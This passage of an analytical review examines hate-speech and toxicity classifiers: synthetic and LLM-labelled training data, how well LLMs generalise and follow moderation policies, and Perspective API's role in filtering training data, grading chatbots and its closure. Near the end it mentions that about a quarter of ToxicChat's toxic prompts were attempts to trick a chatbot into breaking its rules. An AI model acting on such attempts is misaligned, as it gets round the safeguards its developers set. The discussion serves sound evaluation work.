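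Synthetic text worked better as a substitute for human-written posts than as an addition to them. A RoBERTa model trained only on the synthetic texts averaged 0.70 on the three human-written benchmarks, matching the RoBERTa version of Detoxify. A team with no labelled posts of its own could therefore get a usable starting point this way.

*PersonaHate* also includes one of the few experiments that varies the data while keeping its quantity fixed. It compares two training sets of 2,000 texts, one from a single language model about one group and the other from all eight models about all 34 groups. With the more varied set, the average F1 rises from 0.65 to 0.73 according to the paper's table, but from 0.68 to 0.69 according to its text. Variety helps in both versions, as the shortcut explanation predicts, but the discrepancy leaves it unclear whether the benefit is large.

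### Posts from the web labelled by language models

Machine-written text may lack things that real people say. Dang and colleagues instead collected real posts and had language models label them. They took millions of texts from forums and comment pages in a web crawl, without searching for hateful words.

In one experiment, they trained BERT further on 2.8 million of these texts before fine-tuning, by having it predict missing words. This raised its overall macro-F1 from 0.716 to 0.731 when they fine-tuned on seven datasets, and from 0.815 to 0.821 with sixteen. The extra training needs no labels, but the gain is small and shrinks as labelled data increases.

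In another, they added about 46,000 texts labelled by Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized language model, to the seven datasets. BERT's overall score rose from 0.716 to 0.752. Nearly all of the gain came from AHSD, where the score rose from 0.49 to 0.78. The score fell by about 1 point on average across the other fifteen test sets, and it fell on four of the five German ones.

The class balance of the new texts may explain this pattern. Qwen labelled 65% of the English texts hateful or offensive, but only 13% of the German ones. The English additions would have made BERT more likely to flag English posts, which helps on AHSD, where 83% of the tweets count as hateful. The German additions would have made it less likely to flag German posts. Resetting the decision threshold for each language, or adding the same number of texts with the original class balance, could test this explanation.

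The team also had four language models, including Qwen2.5-14B, jointly label a larger set of 240,647 texts, then used the texts to train Qwen and the much smaller Llama 3.2-1B. A small program trained on the human-labelled datasets set how much weight each model's labels received. Adding these labels to the human ones raised Llama's overall score from 0.548 to 0.654, but Qwen's only from 0.761 to 0.767. Qwen had helped to supply the labels, so it had little to learn from them. Even with the added labels, Llama scored lower on average than BERT trained on the seven human-labelled datasets alone. Machine labels can help a small model learn to classify texts more like a large one, but these experiments give little reason to think they add much beyond that.

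### Data that matches the intended use

For real traffic, the main evidence about what kind of data helps comes from *HateDay*, the random sample of one day's tweets in twelve languages and countries. For each, the team compared the targets that public datasets cover with the targets of the hate that annotators found. They wrote the share for each kind of target, such as religion, gender or politics, as two lists of numbers, *a* for the datasets and *h* for the real hate, and calculated the cosine similarity:

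alignment = (*a* · *h*) / (|*a*| |*h*|)

Alignment is 1 if the two lists have the same targets in identical proportions and 0 if they have no target in common. It correlated strongly with how well classifiers detected hate (r = 0.76, p = 0.003). The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with how well they detected it (r = −0.47, p = 0.127).

These correlations are based on only twelve points, and their 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.33 to 0.93 for alignment and from −0.82 to 0.14 for the amount of data. The points aren't fully independent, since the English and American samples share the same academic datasets. The correlation with the amount of data also doesn't show that more data is useless. English has by far the most labelled data, but its sample had a low share of hateful tweets, which lowers average precision whatever the classifier has learned.

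The base rate could also explain part of the link with alignment. India had the highest share of hateful tweets (1.7%) and the highest average precision (42.9%). Across the seven samples whose base rates the paper gives as numbers, the correlation between base rate and the best classifier's average precision is also about 0.75, though it depends almost entirely on India. Repeating the analysis with a measure that does not depend on the base rate would show how much of the link remains.

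Comparing classifiers on the same sample avoids that problem. On the Nigerian tweets, a classifier built for Nigeria had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. The sample has only about 60 hateful tweets, but the gap is large. *HateDay* suggests that matching definitions may be part of the reason, because its annotation guidelines were based partly on those used to train the Nigerian classifier. In India, Perspective did better, scoring 42.9% compared with 7.8% for the best public classifier for the country. Data from the right country is evidently not enough if it differs from real tweets in other ways.

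Zhang and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the training texts matched the benchmark's topics. The benchmark covers hate about subjects that emerged after most datasets were made, including vaccines, masks and the war in Ukraine. They used the *PersonaHate* method to generate 540 labelled texts on those subjects and trained three detectors further on them. F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.70 for Vidgen and colleagues' model, from 0.61 to 0.73 for the Twitter model and from 0.61 to 0.77 for Llama 3.1-8B. These gains are much larger than the half-point gain that 67,000 general texts brought on human-written posts. But the experiment lacks a control with 540 texts on older subjects, so some of the gain may have come from training on balanced classes.

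Matched training data works best, as we would expect if test sets do not resemble real traffic. This doesn't rule out the other explanations, because labelled posts from the intended source bring the right vocabulary, the right labelling rule and often the right class balance together.

### More data or a few hundred labelled posts

If a classifier has already been trained on one or two public datasets, labelling posts from the intended source is usually a better use of money than adding more datasets. Williams and colleagues needed only about 125 tweets for a clear gain when they moved between footballers and politicians. The training set should still include some of the old data, because Ren and colleagues' model did much worse on its original task after training on 500 new posts.

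Where offensive posts are rare, a random sample of a few hundred will contain too few of them to learn from. A team can instead label the posts that its existing classifier scores highest, but at the rate found in the 2026 audit of Twitter, it would still have to label around 2,200 tweets to collect 100 hateful ones. A few hundred labels are enough only where offence is fairly common, as it may be in replies to politicians.

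Posts selected by score are suitable for training, but the team would need a separate random sample to measure precision and recall, because the selected posts leave out whatever the classifier ranks low. If the team can label only a few hundred posts in total, it may do better to use them to set the threshold than to retrain the model, since several of the gains described above could have come largely from a change in how readily the model flags posts.

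Public datasets are still the best option when a platform has no text of its own to label, for example because it has not opened yet. How a dataset defines offensive language then matters more than its size. A site that plans to ban all abuse should start from a dataset like OLID, but one that plans to ban only hate speech should leave OLID's untargeted profanity out of the offensive class, even if that makes the training set smaller.

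## Whether large language models generalise better

A team that can't find a dataset with the right definition could instead write down its rules, give them to a large language model and ask whether each post breaks them.

Large language models have two possible advantages over trained classifiers. They have learned from far more text than any offensive language dataset contains, including ordinary talk about football, religion and chess, so they should depend less on shortcuts. They also read instructions along with the post. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that a classifier learns one fixed set of labelling rules, so a platform that changes its policy may have to label new posts and retrain the classifier. A platform that uses a language model can edit the instructions instead.

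Neither advantage changes the base rate of offensive posts, so precision on real traffic could stay low even if both advantages hold. There is also less evidence on difficult posts than on easy ones. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), large commercial models can agree closely with human moderators on explicit toxicity. But explicit abuse is also what older classifiers detect best on unfamiliar text.

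### Training on 35 datasets and testing on another

*From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that large language models generalise better. The researchers turned 36 English datasets, about 650,000 examples, into questions and answers, with questions such as whether a text should be classified as "hateful". They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on the whole collection and called the result HIPPO. To test the method on unfamiliar data, they trained nine more versions, each without one of the nine datasets used for testing.

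Five of the 17 tasks in the tests require a yes-or-no answer on whether a post is offensive, hateful or sexist. The table gives macro-F1 for those five and the average score over all 17, a few of which use other measures. GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, no extra training | Qwen3-4B, no extra training | Trained without this dataset | Trained on all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
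| AMI18 (misogyny) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| EDOS (sexism) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| HASOC (hateful or offensive) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HatEval (hateful) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| OffensEval 2020 (offensive) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Average of these five | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

On the five basic questions, HIPPO scored only 5 points lower when a dataset was left out of its training. In GenOffense, BERT scored 20 points lower when Dmonte and colleagues left the test dataset out of training. GPT-5 mini, with no extra training, did slightly better than the versions of HIPPO trained with a dataset left out.

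Two of the tests allow a rough comparison with BERT, because GenOffense used nearly the same test posts. After training on seven other datasets, BERT scored 0.53 on HASOC and 0.56 on HatEval. GPT-5 mini scored 0.73 on HASOC and 0.67 on HatEval. On HatEval, it also beat the BERT model trained on HatEval, which scored 0.59.

The other twelve tasks mostly require finer distinctions, such as which kind of sexism a post contains. Leaving out the dataset lowered scores on these tasks by about 18 points. The held-out versions did worse than plain Qwen3-4B on six tasks, three of which involve deciding whether a post has a specific target. In HatEval, 51% of the hateful posts are labelled as targeted, compared with 85% in HASOC and 88% in OffensEval. Edman and colleagues suggest that different guidelines or ways of collecting posts may explain the difference. Their prompts named the categories without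 defining them, so they didn't show how a particular team had separated one category from another.

HIPPO's 5-point loss may understate how much performance drops on new kinds of text, because the 35 remaining datasets usually included one similar to the dataset left out. For example, EDOS remained when AMI18 was left out. The experiment also included no BERT model trained on the same 35 datasets, so the improvement over GenOffense could come from the data as much as from the language model.

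The test posts have also been public for years, and language models may have been trained on them, labels included. In *LLMs and Finetuning*, Nasir, Sharma and Jaidka (2023) reported F1 scores of 0.95 to 1.00 for classifiers built on 7-billion-parameter models and tested on datasets they had not been fine-tuned on, which is better than people agree with one another. They suspected that the models' original training text had included some of the test data. GPT-5 mini does not seem to have memorised the labels, because it scored only 0.41 on HateXplain's three-way labels, but partial exposure could still have helped.

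Specialising in English also made HIPPO worse than plain Qwen3-4B at classifying posts in other languages. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset mostly avoided this decline.

### The sceptics' evidence

In *HateDay*, the random sample of one day's tweets, two language models without extra training did worse than trained classifiers in almost every setting. On English tweets, Llama 3.1 8B had an average precision of 4.6% and Aya 23 8B 3.5%, compared with 9.0% for the best public classifier and 10.1% for Perspective. The base rate can't explain this difference, since all four ranked the same tweets. But both language models were small ones from 2024, chosen because computing power was limited, so their results are poor evidence about larger or newer models.

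GPT-5.1 is a better test of whether large language models generalise better. In the 2026 audit of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that it achieved high recall only with very low precision. So few of the tweets were hateful that even a fairly accurate model could have low precision, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.1 misunderstood the tweets.

The team used GPT-5.1 to give each tweet a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, so the model could not rank the flagged tweets for moderators. A prompt that asked for a rating would partly solve this.

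Ren and colleagues argue that prompting a large model does not avoid the drop in performance between datasets. They cite a comparison on 16 text classification datasets, in which smaller fine-tuned models usually beat large models given only a few examples. But fine-tuned models are normally trained on examples from the same dataset they are tested on, so the comparison is between a classifier on familiar data and a language model on unfamiliar data. A platform without labelled posts can't fine-tune a classifier this way.

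Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, fine-tuned models of different sizes. On a merged set of posts from extremist groups, Gab, Reddit and Stormfront, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a macro-F1 of 0.863, and the far smaller RoBERTa had 0.856. All models scored below 0.50 on the part made up largely of implicit hate. A larger model evidently adds little when there is plenty of labelled data from the same source. They did not test any model on an unfamiliar dataset.

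### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences and found large differences in their answers. If general models had learned what hate speech is, they should give similar answers.

Most of the sentences followed one template. It began with "all" or "some", then named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase, such as "are animals" or "are ruining our country". Many also ended with a call to act against the group. Every group appeared with every phrase and every ending, which gave 7,668 hostile sentences per group. The groups ranged from women and Muslims to college students, anti-vaxxers and Nazis, and some of the names were slurs. Another 318,750 sentences were positive and 60,000 were neutral.

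Of the seven systems, four were general language models, two were moderation endpoints (services from OpenAI and Mistral that check text against a fixed list of harmful categories), and one was Perspective. The average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. The table shows the scores for the sentences about "woke people".

| System | What the score measures | "Woke people" |
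|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation endpoint | confidence that the text is prohibited | 0.943 |
| Mistral Large | severity rating | 0.739 |
| DeepSeek V3 | severity rating | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | severity rating | 0.538 |
| Perspective | toxicity | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o | severity rating | 0.464 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | confidence that the text is prohibited | 0.417 |

Fasching and Lelkes conclude that a platform's choice of system determines what it treats as hate speech. The scores alone can't establish this, because they measure different things. The general models rated each sentence from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning "moderate hate speech". Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, a rating of 5 is about 0.44. GPT-4o's 0.464 therefore means it rated the sentences moderately hateful on average, while the same score from an endpoint would indicate uncertainty about whether to flag them.

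The endpoints also have different cut-offs for flagging text, 0.629 for Mistral's and about 0.40 for OpenAI's. OpenAI's average score of 0.417 is the lowest in the table, yet it is just above that system's cut-off. All the systems except Perspective also gave a yes-or-no answer, and the share of sentences each one flagged would be a fairer comparison than the average scores.

Some disagreements between models are too large for differences in scale to explain. For positive sentences about "alt-right members", Mistral's endpoint gave an average score of 0.957 and GPT-4o gave 0.000. Mistral's endpoint scored this praise slightly higher than hostility towards "woke people", while GPT-4o scored it lower, so converting one scale to the other would not make them agree.

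Another difficulty is that the template for hate speech includes sentences such as "Some Boomers are too sensitive" and "All Nazis are evil". The paper's definition of hate speech covers characteristics such as race, gender and sexual orientation, so a low score for "woke people" could be correct. Consistent with this, average scores were 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation and 0.79 for race, but 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Some of the disagreement is probably about which groups a hate speech rule should protect, which is a policy question.

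The main prompt asked for a hate speech rating without defining hate speech. A smaller experiment with 1,000 sentences tested ten prompts, some with definitions, on the four general models. Each model gave nearly the same answers whichever prompt it received (a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9), but the models still disagreed with one another. The missing definition is therefore unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, though a definition that clearly included or excluded political groups might have changed more answers.

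For each general model and group, the team also estimated a threshold, the rating at which the model became more likely than not to flag a sentence. Mistral Large's threshold was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians and "woke people", about 0.5 for sentences about Asians, and above 0.6 for sentences with slurs for Black people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had thresholds close to zero for some slurs, so they flagged nearly every sentence containing those slurs.

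Fasching and Lelkes interpret these differences as a sign of bias. The differences do show that a single threshold on the ratings would not reproduce a model's own yes-or-no answers. But a higher threshold for a group doesn't mean that the model protects it less. If Mistral Large rates almost every sentence with a slur above 0.6, the model will still flag almost all of them with a threshold of 0.6.

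### Whether newer models still flag harmless text

The positive sentences test for false alarms. Most of the seven systems gave those without slurs an average score below 0.02. Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1, and both gave raised scores to praise of blind people, Republicans and white-collar workers. In HateCheck, the BERT model trained on AHSD had flagged 78% of positive statements that named a group. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 gave positive sentences particularly low scores, so the better general models seem to have largely stopped treating any mention of a group as hate.

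Some of the other high scores may not be mistakes. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. A platform that bans praise of hate groups would want the higher score.

The systems disagreed most about slurs. For sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", with slurs for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those from OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Either could be right, because the sentence alone doesn't show who wrote it. Someone outside the group is probably being offensive, but a member may be using the word affectionately.

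A written policy may not settle how to classify a text. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of four moderation systems, the hate speech policy of Google's safety model ShieldGemma prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. Friendly use of a reclaimed slur fits both clauses. WildGuard, another system in the audit, does not define its category for toxic language and hate speech.

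HIPPO correctly labelled nearly all the harmless sentences in the multilingual versions of HateCheck, but it did poorly on hate containing slurs in those languages, and it performed worst overall in Arabic and Hindi. A model that misses much of the hate in a language will also mislabel few harmless sentences as hateful, as happened with SiftNinja in the original HateCheck.

None of these experiments tests game talk, such as the chess comments that misled the two BERT models.

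### Understanding a post and applying a policy

A model could interpret a post correctly and still misapply a platform's policy. For example, it might correctly identify a tweet as a crude insult with no racial or religious content, yet remove it from a site that allows crude insults. Researchers can test how well a model applies policies, separately from how well it interprets posts, by keeping the posts fixed and changing the policy.

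*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 500 tweets from AHSD. Each model first decided which tweets to remove without being given any rules. It then received a permissive policy, which was to remove only tweets that explicitly dehumanise people because of a characteristic such as race or religion, and a separate strict policy, which was to remove anything disrespectful.

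The permissive policy reversed 51% of Llama's removals and 73% of Mistral's. Barreto and colleagues count every reversal as a success, even for tweets labelled as hate speech, which should stay removed under their own scheme. Counts by label, calculated from the published percentages, are more informative.

| AHSD label | Llama: removed without a policy | Llama: still removed under the permissive policy | Mistral: removed without a policy | Mistral: still removed under the permissive policy |
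|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (150 tweets) | 146 | 112 | 149 | 67 |
| Offensive (200 tweets) | 176 | 58 | 187 | 34 |
| Neither (150 tweets) | 51 | 13 | 78 | 9 |

Llama applied much of the distinction, since it reversed most of its removals of offensive tweets and kept most of its removals of hate speech. Mistral also reversed more than half of its removals of hate speech, as if the policy were mainly an instruction to remove less. Some of those reversals may be correct, because AHSD's definition of hate speech is broader than explicit dehumanisation. Both models still removed some offensive tweets that the policy allowed.

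Without a policy, the models removed 34% and 52% of the tweets that annotators had found neither hateful nor offensive. These rates are very high even for AHSD, where every tweet contains a term from a list of hateful words. The published version of the first prompt also contains an instruction to review a "health claim", because the team used the same wording for an experiment on medical misinformation. If the models received that wording with the tweets, it could have affected their first decisions.

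Llama had initially allowed 99 harmless tweets and 28 hateful or offensive ones. When given only a written version of the strict policy, it removed 37 of the harmless tweets and 24 of the hateful or offensive ones. After fine-tuning on 1,500 tweets labelled according to that policy, it removed only 5 of the harmless tweets and 22 of the hateful or offensive ones. This is an improvement by the paper's own labels, since harmless tweets were supposed to stay up, but the paper treats the lower number of reversals as a failure. For this small model, labelled examples conveyed the standard better than a written description, which weakens the argument that a platform no longer needs a labelled dataset.

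Companies have since built models specifically to follow written policies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends its model for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier and can accept slower answers. TechInformed reports that the model beat a version of GPT-5 on an internal OpenAI test that used several policies, but that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks. *CoPE* (2025) describes a smaller model designed to do the same job at lower cost. None of these claims show how well a model would follow a hate speech policy that conflicts with its training.

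Independent results for larger models come mostly from tests of chatbots and software agents. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks in which the policy varies from case to case. GPT-5.2 had F1 scores of 0.82 on PolicyGuardBench and 0.77 on DynaBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.63 and 0.75. Even the specialised models, which were built to read a policy, did better on the kind of policy and text they had trained on. PolicyGuard-4B scored 0.88 on PolicyGuardBench, which its own developers had made, while DynaGuard scored 0.59. On DynaBench, made by DynaGuard's developers, DynaGuard scored 0.76 and PolicyGuard-4B scored 0.72.

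A platform can also show a model how moderators decided similar cases. Mazzoni and Failla tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read instructions and return a label or score without writing text. One of their five benchmarks uses 41 rules from Facebook's hate speech policy. For each post, they supplied the five most similar past decisions. These examples generally made Jev better at choosing the right rule and at separating harmful posts from harmless ones. They often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it more accurate. In the test on OLID, the past decisions came from OLID, so Jev's result there doesn't show that it would work without labelled posts from the same source.

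*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a similar system, in which moderators update a library of past decisions when the policy changes. In its test collection, a policy change gives new labels to 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. A classifier that had learned the old policy perfectly would mislabel a fifth of the collection after the change. The share could be much smaller in a real policy update, since the collection was built to test such changes.

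The newest general models in these comparisons, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, are about a year old, so current ones may follow policies better. A platform can check by labelling a few hundred of its own posts under its own rules, then running the model on them twice, once with those rules and once with a policy that should reverse some of the labels. If the model gives the same answers both times, it is applying its own standard. That would be a reason to treat the consistency Fasching and Lelkes found across ten prompts with caution, because a model that followed its instructions should have changed its answers wherever the definitions conflicted.

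## What happens when classifiers filter training data and grade chatbots

Researchers built the early offensive language classifiers to help moderators deal with posts and comments. Companies that train language models later applied the same classifiers to web pages and chatbot conversations, which are very different from the tweets and comments the classifiers were trained on.

Before training a chatbot, a developer can use a classifier to score documents collected from the web and drop those that score above a threshold. After training, researchers can give the model a set of prompts and run a classifier on its answers. The share of answers flagged is the model's toxicity rate. Once the chatbot is in use, a classifier can screen users' messages and the chatbot's answers, and block some of them.

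| Role | If the classifier flags harmless text | If it misses offensive text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The model has less text on that subject or in that dialect to learn from | The model learns from the offensive text |
| Grading answers | The model looks more toxic than it is | The model looks safer than it is |
| Screening conversations | A user gets no answer to an ordinary question | The chatbot answers an abusive request or sends an offensive answer |

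Mistakes in filtering training data are the hardest to detect. A user may complain when a classifier blocks their question, but nobody notices when it removes one document from hundreds of millions.

### Perspective API as a measuring instrument

Perspective has served in all three roles. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data, 61 to evaluate language models, and 50 to measure online discussion. Another 83 tested it against other classifiers or benchmarks, and 18 were critiques. It was free, fast and available in 18 languages, and once many papers had used it, researchers needed it to compare new results with earlier ones.

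Its published definition says a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the annotators who labeled its training data were told that either condition was enough. Friendly swearing that drives nobody away could therefore count as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments generally drive people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there. However, people may spend more time on a feed with toxic posts and still leave a discussion in which someone insults them.

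Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. It also processes only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its documentation. Abuse past that point in a long web page does not affect the score unless a developer splits the page into pieces. The score can also depend heavily on language. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

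Many researchers used the toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech or political incivility. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective's F1 on incivility in congressional tweets was at most 0.33 at any threshold. Incivility was probably also rare in that sample. A threshold of zero flags every tweet and gives an F1 of 2*b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the uncivil share, so a maximum of 0.33 means that at most 20% of the tweets were uncivil. If the share was close to 20%, Perspective did no better than flagging everything. If it was 5%, flagging everything would have scored only 0.10, and Perspective's scores did help identify uncivil tweets.

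Despite this record, Perspective beat most open academic models on real traffic in *HateDay*. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published its own tests and some of its data. Closed competitors may have the same faults.

### What filtering removed

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind measured what happens when a developer filters training data with Perspective. They trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and on three filtered versions of it. Each model then continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The last two columns give the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5.

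| Documents removed | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Filtering made the models less toxic by this measure, but it also removed a lot of text that few people would call toxic. Only 0.6% of C4's documents reach the usual threshold of 0.5, so about 96% of the documents the mildest filter removed, and 99% of those the strictest removed, scored below it.

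With the strictest filter, the model predicted text about as well as one with 417 million parameters trained on all of C4. Filtering worsened prediction more for sentences about actresses than about male actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups tested, it worsened prediction most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

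Classifiers' tendency to flag identity terms and dialect is a likely cause, but the experiment does not isolate it. Articles about a minority may also mention violence or discrimination more often, and even an unbiased classifier would flag many of those at a threshold of 0.05. Testing a filter that treated identity terms neutrally but removed the same number of documents would separate the two causes.

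*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar harm from other ways of making models less toxic, such as further training on harmless text. Crowd workers also judged the resulting models worse at continuing text in African-American English. The paper attributes the harm to biased labels in the data used to train toxicity classifiers.

The problem also occurs with filters other than Perspective, and it persisted after 2021. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups more under-represented in the data.

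Filtering may also weaken a model's ability to recognise abuse. When Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on their models' internal representations, its F1 was 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one. This small loss matters if the developer later wants to use the model to screen conversations.

### Grading a model that is rarely toxic

The filtered models were less toxic according to both Perspective and human raters. But after the strongest interventions, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. In the model with the strictest filter, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

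A classifier's precision falls as toxic answers become rarer, so grading gets less reliable as models improve. If a classifier catches 90% of toxic answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, its precision is 92% when a fifth of a model's answers are toxic, but only 18% when 0.5% are. Researchers who then tried to lower the score further would mostly be training the model to avoid harmless answers.

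Welbl and colleagues also compared prompts in two dialects. With the most strictly filtered model, Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the prompts in African-American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters found similar toxicity for both dialects. The team takes this as a sign that automatic grading alone is misleading.

The human sample was too small to support that conclusion. If the 25 continuations for each prompt were independent, Perspective flagged about 1.0% of individual continuations in one dialect and 0.6% in the other. The raters judged 100 continuations per dialect, and their averages had standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so they could not have detected a difference of 0.4 points.

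### One classifier as both filter and grader

When the same classifier filters the training data and grades the model, the grade is not an independent check on the filter. Suppose 1,000 of the model's answers include 10 that are openly abusive, 10 with veiled hate and 20 harmless ones that mention gay people. The classifier misses the veiled hate but flags the other 30. The developer then filters the training data with this classifier and retrains the model, which halves the number of both openly abusive answers and harmless ones that mention gay people.

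The classifier now flags 15 answers, so the measured toxicity rate has fallen by half. But the number of offensive answers has fallen only from 20 to 15, and the chatbot has lost half its harmless answers about gay people. A human grader would notice that the veiled hate had not changed. The classifier misses that hate, and the measured rate falls when harmless answers it wrongly flagged disappear.

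Welbl and colleagues write that they chose Perspective to filter training data because it most closely matched their automatic evaluation, which also used Perspective. In a separate experiment on screening the model's output, they avoided filtering and grading with the same tool by training a BERT classifier on Civil Comments. This classifier was only partly independent of Perspective, because Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, had also organised the labelling of Civil Comments.

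Hartmann and colleagues describe datasets whose toxicity labels came from Perspective's scores. Researchers trained models on those labels and then evaluated the models with Perspective, so a model that copied Perspective's mistakes would get a better result than one that corrected them.

How much this has distorted published results is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues drew on the literature and did not measure the effect. Human ratings in the DeepMind study show that at least some of the improvement was real. Researchers could test for distortion directly by filtering the same data with two unrelated classifiers, training a model on each version, and having both classifiers and a panel of people grade both models. If each classifier gave a better score to the model trained on data it had filtered, and people saw no such difference, the gap between the classifier's two scores would measure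 the distortion.

### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, with good reason, since slurs change and the early versions made well-known mistakes with identity terms. But it did not publish version numbers, so researchers could not tell which version had produced a score.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 in the original scores, which date from 2020 or earlier, to 11,676. They report this as a 49% fall, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, even though the text was the same.

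The team also rescored answers from the 37 models in HELM, a benchmark of language models. The toxicity rates of 13 models changed, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first place means least toxic. Its rate fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but many other models had nearly the same rate. The least toxic models hardly moved. Even before the classifier was retrained, the ranking was based on differences too small for it to measure reliably.

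Copying old results into new papers does more damage. For UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations, averaged across prompts, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text only months later. A team that scored its own method in 2023 and copied UDDIA's published figure could have reported an improvement of nearly 10 points that came entirely from Jigsaw's update.

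### What the closure does to past results

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason and says that Jigsaw will not help users move to another service.

After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to repeat a published measurement or score a new chatbot. New models can't be added on the same scale to the toxicity rankings in HELM or to the results of papers based on RealToxicityPrompts. Readers won't be able to check a paper's averages unless it also published the texts and their individual scores.

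Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare a replacement with Perspective on the same texts. The archive holds scores and record numbers but not the texts, some of which may no longer be available. Researchers also can't use it to recover the older versions of Perspective that many papers used. They could train a model to imitate the archived scores, which would roughly extend the old scale to new texts but would also reproduce its errors.

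The obvious replacements for Perspective have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, but users can save and rerun it. OpenAI's moderation service, like Perspective, is free and runs on a model that its owner can change.

Replacing one classifier with another can also change the result. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, reports that Detoxify and OpenAI's service give substantially different toxicity rates for the same messages. It also finds that chatbots' answers are more toxic in conversations where users are more toxic. Chatbots could be responding in kind, but an offensive word might also raise both scores if the user writes it and the chatbot politely repeats it.

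### Social media classifiers and chatbot conversations

People type different things to a chatbot than they post on social media. They ask questions and give instructions, and a request for something offensive may be polite. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in spring 2023. The team labeled 7.1% of them toxic. They tested four existing systems and eight versions of RoBERTa: six trained on one older dataset each, one on all six datasets combined, and one on half of the new prompts. The table omits the six single-dataset versions, whose F1 scores ranged from 0 to 0.52.

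| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 for toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 91% | 3% | 0.05 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 84% | 12% | 0.21 |
| HateBERT | 6% | 77% | 0.12 |
| ToxDectRoBERTa | 76% | 22% | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa, six older datasets | 50% | 37% | 0.43 |
| RoBERTa, ToxicChat | 76% | 69% | 0.72 |

About a quarter of the toxic prompts were attempts to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules, often in harmless-looking words. Classifiers made for social media weren't designed to catch these attempts, but recall would have been low even without them. Perspective would have found only about 3% of the remaining toxic prompts, and OpenAI's service about 12%.

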